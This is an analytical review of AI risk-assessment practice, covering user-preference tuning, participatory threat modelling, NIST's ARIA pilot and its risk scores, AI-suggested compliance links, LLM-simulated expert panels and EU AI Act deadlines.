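A second difficulty is turning the circumstances of a workplace into measurable targets. If a port wants to avoid congestion, its developers could try to reduce the average error, the share of ships that arrive more than two hours off schedule, or the errors on the busiest days. A different model might perform best on each target. ATC adds that the process relies heavily on what users say, which may be biased, and that users have a limited understanding of how one target affects another.

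### The firms that nobody asked

The planner who puts accuracy first keeps the current model, with its 3-hour errors for small shipping firms. If the port assigns berths by predicted arrival time, these firms' ships may lose berths they would have reached on time. The firms do not use the software, so the chatbot never asks them about their priorities. Port operators in the project raised the danger of favouritism themselves, but another port's staff might not, especially if the large lines are its best customers.

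The imaginary bank has the same problem. Fikardos and colleagues list board members, managers, bankers, technical staff, legal advisers and users as the people who fill in its cards, but not the clients whose incomes the model predicts.

*Ethics and Trust from a Human-Centric Perspective* (Følstad, 2024), a presentation for the project, distinguishes trust, which is "in the eye of the beholder", from trustworthiness, which is a characteristic of the AI system. But it also describes optimising trustworthiness according to user groups' preferences, which can't be right for every quality. When the planner changes a preference, the small firms' errors stay the same until someone changes the model. A system tuned to the planner's preferences may suit the planner better without deserving more trust from anyone else.

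There is still a good case for asking users. Someone always makes the trade-off, and if nobody asks users, a developer may make it without telling anyone. A newsroom and a hospital also need different trade-offs, and their staff know things about the work that a developer does not.

It is reasonable to let users make a choice when they bear most of its consequences, and to set a minimum standard when other people do. Port planners can decide how detailed an explanation they want, but they should not be free to trade away the small firms' accuracy. Similarly, a journalist who prefers speed should not be free to weaken a tool's protection of a source's identity. Safety in hospitals needs a minimum standard for the same reason.

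TOP can already enforce such standards, because it removes unacceptable options before it applies the weights. Suppose the port required an average error of no more than 2.5 hours for every group of firms. TOP would remove the current model, and the planner who prefers accuracy would get mild reweighting. That planner's preference would affect only the choice between the two acceptable options.

Limiting the error itself is better than limiting the gap between groups. A model with a 3-hour error for everybody has no gap, but it makes the large lines worse off without helping the small firms.

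Even a well-chosen limit raises the total error, because mild reweighting adds 18 minutes to the error for large lines, which have four times as many ships as the small firms. A port authority could reasonably object if those 18 minutes caused queues for everyone. Somebody therefore has to justify the 2.5-hour figure, and the small firms should help, because they know how large an error has to be before they lose a berth.

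The project's Ethical Compass raises the same problem more acutely. CORDIS describes it as a way for AI systems to adapt to individual ethical preferences, and says the project draws on theories of virtue, duty and the consequences of actions. If two doctors' preferences produced different risk predictions for the same patient, the patient's treatment could depend on who was on duty. Hospitals write guidelines partly to limit how much existing disagreements between doctors affect patients. An ethical setting for each doctor would work against that aim, unless it changed only how the software presents a prediction.

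### Feedback during design and in daily use

According to CORDIS, the project's official objective was a chatbot whose conversations could drive "continuous trustworthiness improvement cycles". In principle, TOP supports this better than HRM or AI_TAF because a user request or a drop in performance can restart the whole process.

Most of the feedback that the project has described in detail came from design work, in which people attended workshops, tried prototypes and commented on components. Fikardos and colleagues also presented TOP to 22 experts in fields such as AI, law and risk management, and changed it in response, for instance by separating methods that assess a system from methods that improve it. Neither they nor Ruston McAleer and Borotis give an example of a user's preference changing a model already in daily use.

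Continuous operation may also be difficult. Fikardos and colleagues warn that testing remedies can take a lot of computing power and slow down a system when time is short. Ruston McAleer and Borotis recommend Spyderisk for checks before deployment and for validating systems already deployed, but say only that it could be used in daily operation.

In March 2025, halfway through the project, CORDIS still described real-world piloting as upcoming. In an article published before July 2026, Ruston McAleer and Borotis report what users in the three settings wanted but give no figures on whether the tools improved any decisions. According to CORDIS, the evaluation plan has two testing stages and covers user experience and adoption. Those measures can show whether staff like the tools and keep using them, but not whether the predictions became fairer or staff became better at spotting wrong ones.

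Ports are a good place to test this, because a port can check each prediction when the ship arrives. It could compare predicted with actual arrival times for large and small firms, before and after a change that users asked for. It could also show half its planners the accuracy estimate for each prediction and see whether they overrule more of the bad predictions, and fewer of the good ones, than the other half.

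## Assessment with people outside the organisation

THEMIS 5.0 collected the priorities of clinicians, journalists and port operators, but AI also affects people who never use it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted publicly reported incidents by who was harmed, and in most of them the victims had not been using the system. One example was a magazine that unknowingly received AI-written submissions. Such cases may be reported more often than a user's private trouble with a chatbot, but an assessor who asks only staff and users could still miss a lot of harm.

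Two projects involved people from outside the organisation. In Britain, researchers asked members of the public to describe their own cybersecurity threats. In the United States, NIST had people try AI applications and combined their ratings into a risk score.

### Asking people what threatens them

In threat modelling, security experts try to anticipate who might attack a system and how. *Participatory Threat Modelling* (Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) argues that experts usually rely on their own experience and assumptions, and so overlook many kinds of abuse. For example, most threat models for smart homes do not consider that the attacker could be a current or former partner.

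Suppose a couple controls their front-door lock with an app, and one of them holds the administrator account. After they separate, that person can still see when the door opens and can unlock it from anywhere. The lock has no vulnerability in the usual sense, because it responds correctly to an authorised user, and stronger encryption would not help. HRM would probably rate the risk as small, because a jealous ex-partner has few of the hacker traits in its adversary profile.

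Slupska and colleagues held eight workshops with about 90 people in total. Four took place in person in the UK and four online because of the pandemic. They advertised on noticeboards, on social media and in newsletters, and told people they needed no expertise. They ran some workshops with campaign groups, including Victims of Image Crime.

Each session had four parts. First, the organisers introduced themselves and explained their aims. Second, they asked what participants wanted to protect online, what made them feel threatened and what they wanted to improve. People could type anonymous answers on their own devices, and the answers appeared on a shared screen for others to react to. The third part was "tech support", in which the organisers helped people change their settings, and the fourth was a general discussion about cybersecurity. Participants could attend without contributing to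 the research. The team collected 419 typed answers, recorded four focus groups and later interviewed seven people.

Participants mentioned stolen passwords and online banking, as an expert would. But they often worried more about their reputations and relationships, and one feared being "publicly shamed" more than losing money. Many of the threats they described would be hard to enter in an ordinary assessment:

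| What participants described | Why an ordinary assessment may miss it |
|---|---|
| Ex-partners post intimate images and videos | The attacker may never have broken into anything |
| Strangers keep sharing links to those images, and pornography sites refuse to remove them | The harm happens on systems that the victim does not own |
| An online bank uses a trans customer's legal name, which risks outing the customer with every payment | The name is correct and the bank's system is working as designed |
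| A man giving technical support sees a woman's private files | The woman gave him access |
| Employers find old personal data | The data may be public |

All of these are hard to assess by starting from an organisation's assets. The bank would list its customer database and rate the chance that someone steals it. But the trans customer's safety is not one of the bank's assets, and it can be endangered without a theft.

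### What happened to the answers

Some participants improved their own security during the workshops, although many did not have time both to identify threats and to address them. Slupska and colleagues believe the sessions empowered people, but they report no measurements of this.

Participants also proposed remedies that they could not carry out themselves. Some suggested an "erase me button" to delete a person's data from any website. Others wanted laws, platforms accountable to their users, and school lessons about consent to data-sharing, rather than more tools. The workshops were not part of any company's risk assessment, so no bank or pornography site had to respond to these proposals.

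Slupska and colleagues do not call their study fully participatory because participants did not help design the method. They recommend a series of workshops instead of single sessions. Some later researchers have spent far longer with participants. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with researchers, describes one who ran security and privacy workshops with teenagers for over a year before starting the formal study.

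*Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) used the method with young Chinese women who live alone. It acknowledges that the method has priming effects, so the exercise can influence the answers. Someone who has just listed dangers may well rate them as more likely than she would have beforehand. The answers are therefore better evidence that a threat exists than of how often it occurs.

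### NIST's test with human users

NIST's ARIA programme gives outsiders a narrower task. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss a television series without spoilers. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private data.

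The pilot tested applications at three levels:

- In model testing, each application received a fixed set of prompts. The meal planner had to suggest hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then adapt them for a vegetarian, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the meal planner to include an allergen.
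- In field testing, people used the applications as they might in daily life, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Field testers rated the information from 1 to 7 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also rated their agreement with statements such as that the application had revealed spoilers. Separately, seven expert annotators labelled problems in 508 dialogues from across the pilot (NIST, 2025).

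### From answers to a risk score

The analysts converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk. They then combined the numbers in a "measurement tree". The answers to each question become one score, and the scores for the questions become one score for the testers and another for the annotators. The average of these two is the score for that level of testing. The highest of the three levels becomes the application's overall score. NIST published three examples:

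| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest level is a cautious choice, because good results on two levels cannot hide a bad result on the third. But it also means the field testers often do not affect the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from experts' judgements of its replies to scripted prompts. The testers' own score would have had to rise from 2.03 to above 9 to change it. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples produced the high model-testing scores.

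Only the TV guide's overall score is determined by field testing, and it depends on whether the median or the mean is used. The testers' scores on five questions were 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0 for spoilers. The pilot used the median, which is 5.00. The mean is 3.33, which would have reduced the field-testing score to 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the highest-scoring level, and the overall risk would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29.

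A median can also hide the views of a minority. If ten testers give the best possible answer and nine give the worst, the median is the best possible score. This matters because people may disagree for good reason. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) discusses a study in which men rated the same AI responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that majority votes can leave out the views of those most exposed to a harm.

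The testers' zero for spoilers shows a limit on what users can notice. Annotators scored the TV guide's rule-breaking in field tests at 3.26, but testers may not have recognised a spoiler for a series they had not seen. The two groups also judged slightly different things, since annotators counted withholding permitted information as a violation, while testers were asked only about spoilers. The experts also had difficulty, answering "unable to determine" in the first round of labels in 111 of the 741 cases where they considered whether an application had broken a rule.

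Testers and annotators mostly rated the applications favourably. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules. NIST concludes that combining the three levels of testing can give insight into an application's performance and impacts. It does not rank the applications, because the scores come from different applications and tasks and do not yet include a measure of uncertainty. After the testing, NIST matched the questions to the qualities it wanted to measure. It plans to do this before testing in future.

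Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can help reveal impacts "that are not known ahead of time". Red teamers were asked in the pilot's questionnaire whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario. That question is the most likely to reveal something new, but the answers do not count towards the risk score.

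The field testers were also all users. A dinner guest with a nut allergy depends on the meal planner too, but would never see its questionnaire. Organisations running similar tests could recruit people like this guest, and can now follow a planning manual that NIST published in September 2026.

### Do outsiders name different risks?

Research comparing the public's concerns with experts' lists of risks suggests that the two overlap in their broad categories, but that the experts' lists have gaps. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used an expert taxonomy of harms to sort the risks that lay people named, and had to add four categories: academic repercussions, workplace repercussions, lost productivity and legal consequences. All four can happen to an individual who relies on AI at work or in class.

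The count of four missing categories depends on how the experts divided up their list, so it is not a rate of overlap. A general heading for "economic harm" might have covered lost productivity and some of the workplace repercussions. Lay people also had blind spots. They tended to rate physical harm, such as injury or death, as less likely than other risks.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from about 575,000 Reddit posts. They did this without consulting any expert list, then compared the result with existing taxonomies. They report that it reliably covers the risks that experts had defined and adds finer distinctions, such as between kinds of privacy violation. Over 18 months, they also saw newer harms emerge, including security breaches by AI agents and grief when a company discontinues an AI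 companion.

Almost any risk will come up somewhere in half a million posts, so the posts' coverage of the experts' risks is less impressive than it sounds. A language model selected the posts, and about 15 of the 50 checked were not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues rely on a later sorting step to remove such posts. The distinctions are more useful than the coverage, because a developer can do more about a particular way that an agent leaks data than about "privacy".

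The risks people name also depend on what they are asked. In *What People See (and Miss)*, participants most often mentioned risks to society and culture, especially before they had seen any scenarios. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analysed users' reports about particular chatbots and found that they mainly concerned basic performance failures. Someone asked about AI in general may think of democracy, while someone whose chatbot has just invented a reference will complain about that. An assessor who wants to know how a system fails should therefore ask about that system.

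### The argument for participation

The case for including outsiders has three premises:

1. Affected people know relevant things that the organisation does not.
2. A workshop, test or other process can bring this knowledge out.
3. Someone with the power to change the system acts on it.

If all three are true, participation should reduce harm. If any one is false, it may only use up people's time.

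### Who is in the room

There is good evidence that affected people have relevant knowledge. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawai'i examined an AI-generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom and saw at once that it was wrong. One pointed out that somebody in Kansas might have believed it. But educators who had recently arrived from the mainland were less able to recognise some harms than their Native Hawaiian and long-established local colleagues.

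A handful of volunteers may not represent everybody affected. In the British workshops, 66% of those who gave their gender were women, and participants tended to be well educated and fairly comfortable with technology. The organisers did not record race or ethnicity until the last three workshops and never recorded disability or class, which they regard as a significant oversight. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

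However, a representative sample is often the wrong tool for discovering a threat. Suppose that one in 200 of a bank's customers faces a particular danger. A random sample of 90 customers would have only a 36% chance of including any of them, and those included might not want to talk about it. A single session with a support group for people facing that danger would probably uncover it straight away.

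The objection is much stronger when the bank sets priorities. The support group can show that the danger exists, but not whether it affects 50 customers or 5,000. The bank would need a survey to find that out. Even a rare danger may deserve attention if it is severe.

### The cost of being asked

Participation also takes work, and the same people often do it. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), which records a series of US workshops, Tamara Kneese warned of "stakeholder fatigue" when organisations keep going back to the same community experts. Survivors of abuse may also have to describe the worst thing that has happened to them. The British organisers scheduled extra breaks in sensitive sessions and named a person whom distressed participants could talk to.

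Organisations can at least pay the people they consult. Paying twelve people €30 an hour for a three-hour workshop would cost €1,080, little compared with the cost of building most AI systems. *SoK* (2023), a guide to research with people at risk, suggests paying outside experts, helping their organisations in return for their time, or making them co-authors. Another speaker at the US workshops, Alex Givens, suggested working through civil society organisations, which have more resources to answer questions and do research.

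People may also be unable to share what they know if the process requires technical language. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a simple scheme that queer participants used to classify harms from AI. The scheme covers what a system produces (content), the behaviour it encourages (conduct), the connections it makes or cuts off (contact) and the terms on which people use it (contract). In *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) had 50 citizens and 50 legal professionals in the EU and the US write stories about a future legal dispute involving AI instead of sorting harms into categories. They then looked for risks and benefits in the stories.

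Existing complaints can sometimes make a workshop unnecessary. Erie Meyer of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told the National Academies' workshop how the agency had used its database of consumer complaints to study banks' chatbots. Many customers had written that they could not reach a human, without using the word "chatbot", so staff found their complaints by searching for "human". This method takes no more of the public's time, but it misses anyone who did not complain. Using Reddit posts raises a further problem because, as Rowe and colleagues accept, people who post in public have not thereby agreed to take part in research.

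### Consultation without influence

The third premise has the least support. The British participants had nobody to present their demands to, and an ARIA field tester who found an allergen in a recipe could report it but not withdraw the application. The EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, but Kieslich and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor NIST's framework legally obliges anyone to include citizens or vulnerable groups in assessing risks or deciding which to accept.

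An organisation can hold a workshop, ignore what it hears and still advertise that it consulted the community. This may be worse than not consulting them, because it uses up the participants' goodwill and makes the assessment look more thorough than it was.

Defenders of participation can reply that influence does not require a veto. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the complaints in its findings on chatbots, although the customers who complained had no vote. Outsiders may also ask for something impossible or harmful to others, so somebody has to weigh their requests. The trans customer's bank may need the legal name for its records, but it could perhaps show a chosen name on the card and in the app, which would remove much of the danger.

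Givens recommended that organisations publish what they learned from communities and what they changed as a result. Kneese recommended that they slow down deployment so that they have time to use the feedback before anyone is harmed. An organisation could go slightly further and give a written answer to each threat participants raise, stating either the change it will make and the date, or its reason for refusing. It could still refuse everything, but participants, journalists or regulators could read its reasons.

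## Risk assessors who work with AI suggestions

Organisations have started to use AI to write parts of their risk assessments. It can suggest which rules a security measure satisfies, find past incidents relevant to a new product, advise on security settings, or estimate how often an attack will succeed. The assessor then has to check the AI's work, as a radiologist checks software's marks on a scan. The assessor's job may be harder in one respect, because a missed tumour usually comes to light when the patient gets worse, while a wrong entry in an assessment can stay there until an auditor or an attacker finds it.

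### How one wrong link spreads

A small company that sells software in Europe may have to follow several rulebooks, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, its data-protection law and ISO 27001. Many of their questions overlap, so compliance software links similar ones and copies the company's answer from one to the others. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examined this feature in CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms for small firms. On both, AI can suggest new links for a person to accept.

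Suppose a company has five rulebooks. Each has one question about whether the company scans its products for known vulnerabilities and one about whether it fixes them on time. The five scanning questions are correctly linked to each other, and so are the five fixing questions. The company scans everything but is months behind on fixing. An error could spread like this:

1. The AI suggests a link between a scanning question in one rulebook and a fixing question in another, because their wording is similar.
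2. An assessor accepts the link.
3. The software follows links in a chain, so if A links to B and B links to C, all three belong to one group. The new link therefore merges the two groups into one group of ten.
4. An employee truthfully answers "yes" to one scanning question, attaches the scan report and clicks save.
5. The software copies the "yes" and the report to the other nine questions.

The company now claims under all five rulebooks that it fixes vulnerabilities on time. One wrong link turned a true answer into five false ones, each with a document attached. The error is hard to spot in the audit trail, which has a separate entry for each of the ten answers even though a person made only one decision.

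Wrong answers spread in the same way. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an employee who attaches a scan that covered only one of a product's three components, and the software copies the mistake to three more questions. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an assistant that drafts answers to several similar questions, and the user can accept all the drafts at once.

To estimate how many claims rest on one answer, Kekatos and colleagues use this formula:

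Claims ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

F is the number of rulebooks, and k is the average number of questions that a question is linked to in each of the other rulebooks. With five rulebooks, one wrong answer produces 5 wrong claims if k is 1, and 13 if k is 3. The paper estimates that k is between 2 and 5 for typical sets of questions but gives no counts to support this.

They also call the result an upper bound, but the real number can exceed it when links form chains. In the example above, the wrong link raises k only from 1 to 1.05. The formula's estimate rises from 5 claims to 5.2, while the real number rises from 5 to 10.

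Kekatos and colleagues studied software design and had no data on users. They read the code of the two platforms, which they help to build, and rated 11 commercial products from public descriptions. They judged their own platforms the most exposed, because these platforms save small firms work by copying answers. Nobody yet knows how often assessors accept wrong links. Kekatos and colleagues propose measuring how quickly people answer and how many claims rest on a single document. CYBERFORT's first 109 users, at 43 firms, could already supply much of this data.

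### Suggestions from past incidents

AI can also point assessors to risks they had not considered. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested software that searches 2,034 reported AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. For each incident it finds, the software writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the product, rates the risk's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests countermeasures.

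The 21 participants were graduate students and researchers with experience with AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram if their approach had changed. One participant's first diagram focused on technical risks, and the revised one added ethics, governance and bias. Another participant replaced a list of risks with a sequence of steps for imagining scenarios, sorting the risks, setting priorities and planning countermeasures.

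On average, participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity, rigour and feasibility. One said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incident descriptions made it "more defensible".

No independent expert rated the plans, and a more defensible judgement is not necessarily a better one. The study also had no control group, so some participants might have improved their plans just by thinking about them for another hour. The second participant's new steps closely match RiskLens's features, so the diagram may show only that this person had learned how the software works.

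Tang and colleagues do not report how many suggestions participants accepted or rejected, but they describe some objections. One participant pointed out that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Another thought that some suggestions applied only in certain countries. A third found a scenario about someone who had overshared with an AI "a little bit disconnected" from the privacy incident it was based on.

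Participants were asked which combination of features helped most. The most popular answer, chosen by seven participants, was the AI-written scenarios and countermeasures without the real incidents. Six chose all the features together.

In response to the participants' objections, the researchers added 13 criteria for comparing incidents with products, including the country, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and retrained the software. They then used GPT-4o to compare the software's recommendations with those of a simple text search. GPT-4o chose the new version's recommendations 91.4% of the time, up from 86.2% for the old version. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used in training, and its evaluation of the new version used new criteria, so the increase is weak evidence that assessors would find more risks.

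### Following advice they doubt

The RiskLens participants could object to a suggestion when they knew something about the product or the law. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) studied people who often lacked such knowledge. Its 15 participants, none of them security professionals, set up a work laptop with advice from a chatbot. They did not write cybersecurity policy, although the paper's subtitle refers to it.

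The five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. After three tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or running two antivirus programs at once.

Participants followed bad advice in 16 of the 30 remaining tasks. The researchers also write that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks, so the number is uncertain. Four participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness very low but still followed its advice.

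People were more likely to follow advice they doubted when they did not know the subject. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the instructions but had "little confidence in their correctness". Most people distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock, since the danger of leaving a work laptop unlocked is obvious.

Participants also tended to find the chatbot's bad advice about whether to change a Windows setting more convincing when it told them exactly where to find that setting. One participant's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 on the screen-lock task, apparently because the directions were correct. Another lost all trust in the firewall advice, but only after trying to apply the advice in the wrong program.

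The study probably exaggerates how often people would follow such advice if they were free to ignore it. Participants were told to complete each task "based on the advice" of the chatbot and could not look anything up online. One wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it". But employees may feel the same about their company's official chatbot. An experienced security manager should do better than the participants, but an administrator at a small firm who has to answer questions about an unfamiliar rulebook is in much the same position.

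### Human experts and simulated ones

Krisper's proposal to replace ranks with real values requires someone to estimate those values. One established way is a Delphi panel, in which experts make separate estimates, see what the others said, and then revise their own. These panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as the experts.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the French non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals or spies use AI. One kind was ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which attackers lock a firm's files until it pays. For these attacks, the researchers compared nine human experts with five simulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst.

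The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. The experts estimated how these factors would change if the criminals had AI that could solve increasingly hard security problems.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage were each half the human ones, their estimate of total risk would be an eighth of the human figure. The largest difference between the two sets of estimates for the increase in total risk was more than tenfold.

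The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes as the AI became more capable, but the simulated ones showed no such pattern. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less, although they were told it could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower.

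These results do not show which group was closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true values. They do suggest that simulated experts are more cautious, but a second study contradicts this. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each playing five experts. (Fritz also contributed to the SaferAI study.) These were the median estimates for the most capable AI:

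| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's product is 30% below the human one, and Opus 4.1's is 13 times as high as the human one. Even the direction of the error may depend on the model, so an organisation cannot correct for simulated experts with a fixed factor.

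The main argument for simulated experts is that they are cheap and fast. SaferAI had to approach 43 people to recruit a panel of nine, and a human panel takes weeks or months. Repeating the exercise with simulated experts took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few human experts know both AI and the relevant area of risk.

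Simulated experts also did well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz showed them how most AI agents had performed on a security test and had them predict another agent's result. The average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. But the ranges the simulated experts gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

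### What a simulated expert cannot supply

Simulated experts who share one model do not provide independent opinions. One question in the ransomware exercise asked for the average ransom, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims.

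The panel's feedback then made things worse. One of the experts played by Opus 4.1 had read the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After seeing a summary of the others' answers, it lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." People also give in to majorities, but agreement among separate people is better evidence than agreement among answers from one model.

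A simulated expert also lacks unwritten local knowledge. This may not matter much for estimates about criminals in general. The human experts pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is not technical, and that one operation, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The simulated experts' answers also included access to criminal networks as a barrier. But a language model lacks the information that a hospital ward shares one login unless somebody supplies it, and such facts are much of what an expert contributes when assessing a particular hospital.

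A simulated expert cannot take responsibility for an estimate, so a person still has to check it. SaferAI used only simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack, and one human expert reviewed all their estimates. That person saw the AI's numbers first. Murray and colleagues warn about this problem in another part of their work, where experts who reviewed finished models may have stayed too close to the figures they were shown.

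Some odd results remained after the review. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates implied that current AI reduces the total harm. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But the simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the starting data did. This left out some of the worst outcomes and accounted for part of the reduction. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

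### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is for assessors to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, a practice that has reduced over-reliance in other settings. Delphi panels follow the same principle, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the SaferAI study, has experts make individual estimates before any discussion. In the ransom example, the correct answer from Opus 4.1 appears only in the first round. The RiskLens participants also drew their own diagrams before seeing the suggestions, but no group did the reverse, so that study cannot show whether the order matters.

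The best-tested safeguard is to ask precise questions. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question to make clear it meant only victims who pay, and all ten simulated experts then gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000. Organisations that use simulated experts should also use more than one model, since changing the model altered the estimates more than changing the simulated expert did.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging every use of AI in an assessment, including the user, the AI's instructions and a digital fingerprint of its output. The fingerprint can prove that the output has not changed but cannot reproduce it, so the log should also keep the output itself. Some evidence suggests that detailed records help. Lorenz and Fritz had to read Opus 4.1's step-by-step reasoning to discover why it had misjudged the ransom, because the explanations it gave with its estimates did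 not mention the calculation.

Lit and colleagues suggest that chatbots should display advice separately from step-by-step instructions and cite sources that employees can check, such as the company's security policy. They have not tested either idea, though their participants' behaviour makes the first plausible.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that a person confirm any copied answer that would overwrite an existing answer or fill in a mandatory question from an optional one. This would not have stopped the error in the five-rulebook example if the fixing questions were still blank and all ten questions were mandatory. Requiring confirmation of every copied answer would catch more errors at first, but people who have to approve nine answers at a time may soon stop reading them.

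Checking the link itself would probably work better. Before an assessor accepts a link, the software could list all the questions the link would join. An assessor who saw five questions about scanning next to five about fixing would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, and would have to make only one decision. Nobody has tested this either, but a simple trial could mix some wrong links into the AI's suggestions, show the full list to half the assessors, and compare how many wrong and correct links each half accepts.

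## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The methods described so far leave each organisation to decide who assesses a risk, whom to consult and who has the last word. The EU's AI Act, a law from 2024, assigns some of these jobs. Most fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. (In the legal definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, "operator" covers both of these bodies and does not mean the technician who runs the system.)

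### What applies in December 2026

The Act's most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems. Many were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text before and after the changes.

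An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as in employment or emergency triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. This second group includes many medical devices.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
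| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72), complaints (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (including Articles 9, 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products under Annex I (including Articles 9, 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

The date for Article 72 has little practical effect for now, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those the EU postponed.

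Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a company that sells its first copy of a triage system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties, and its customers are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage repairs, since rebuilding a model to remove an error may count as a significant change and end the exemption.

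The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But the delay is substantial for anyone who wants better oversight, because it postpones the rules on overseers, instructions and impact assessments.

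### Which rules cover a triage system

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The guidelines classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. They exclude tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls.

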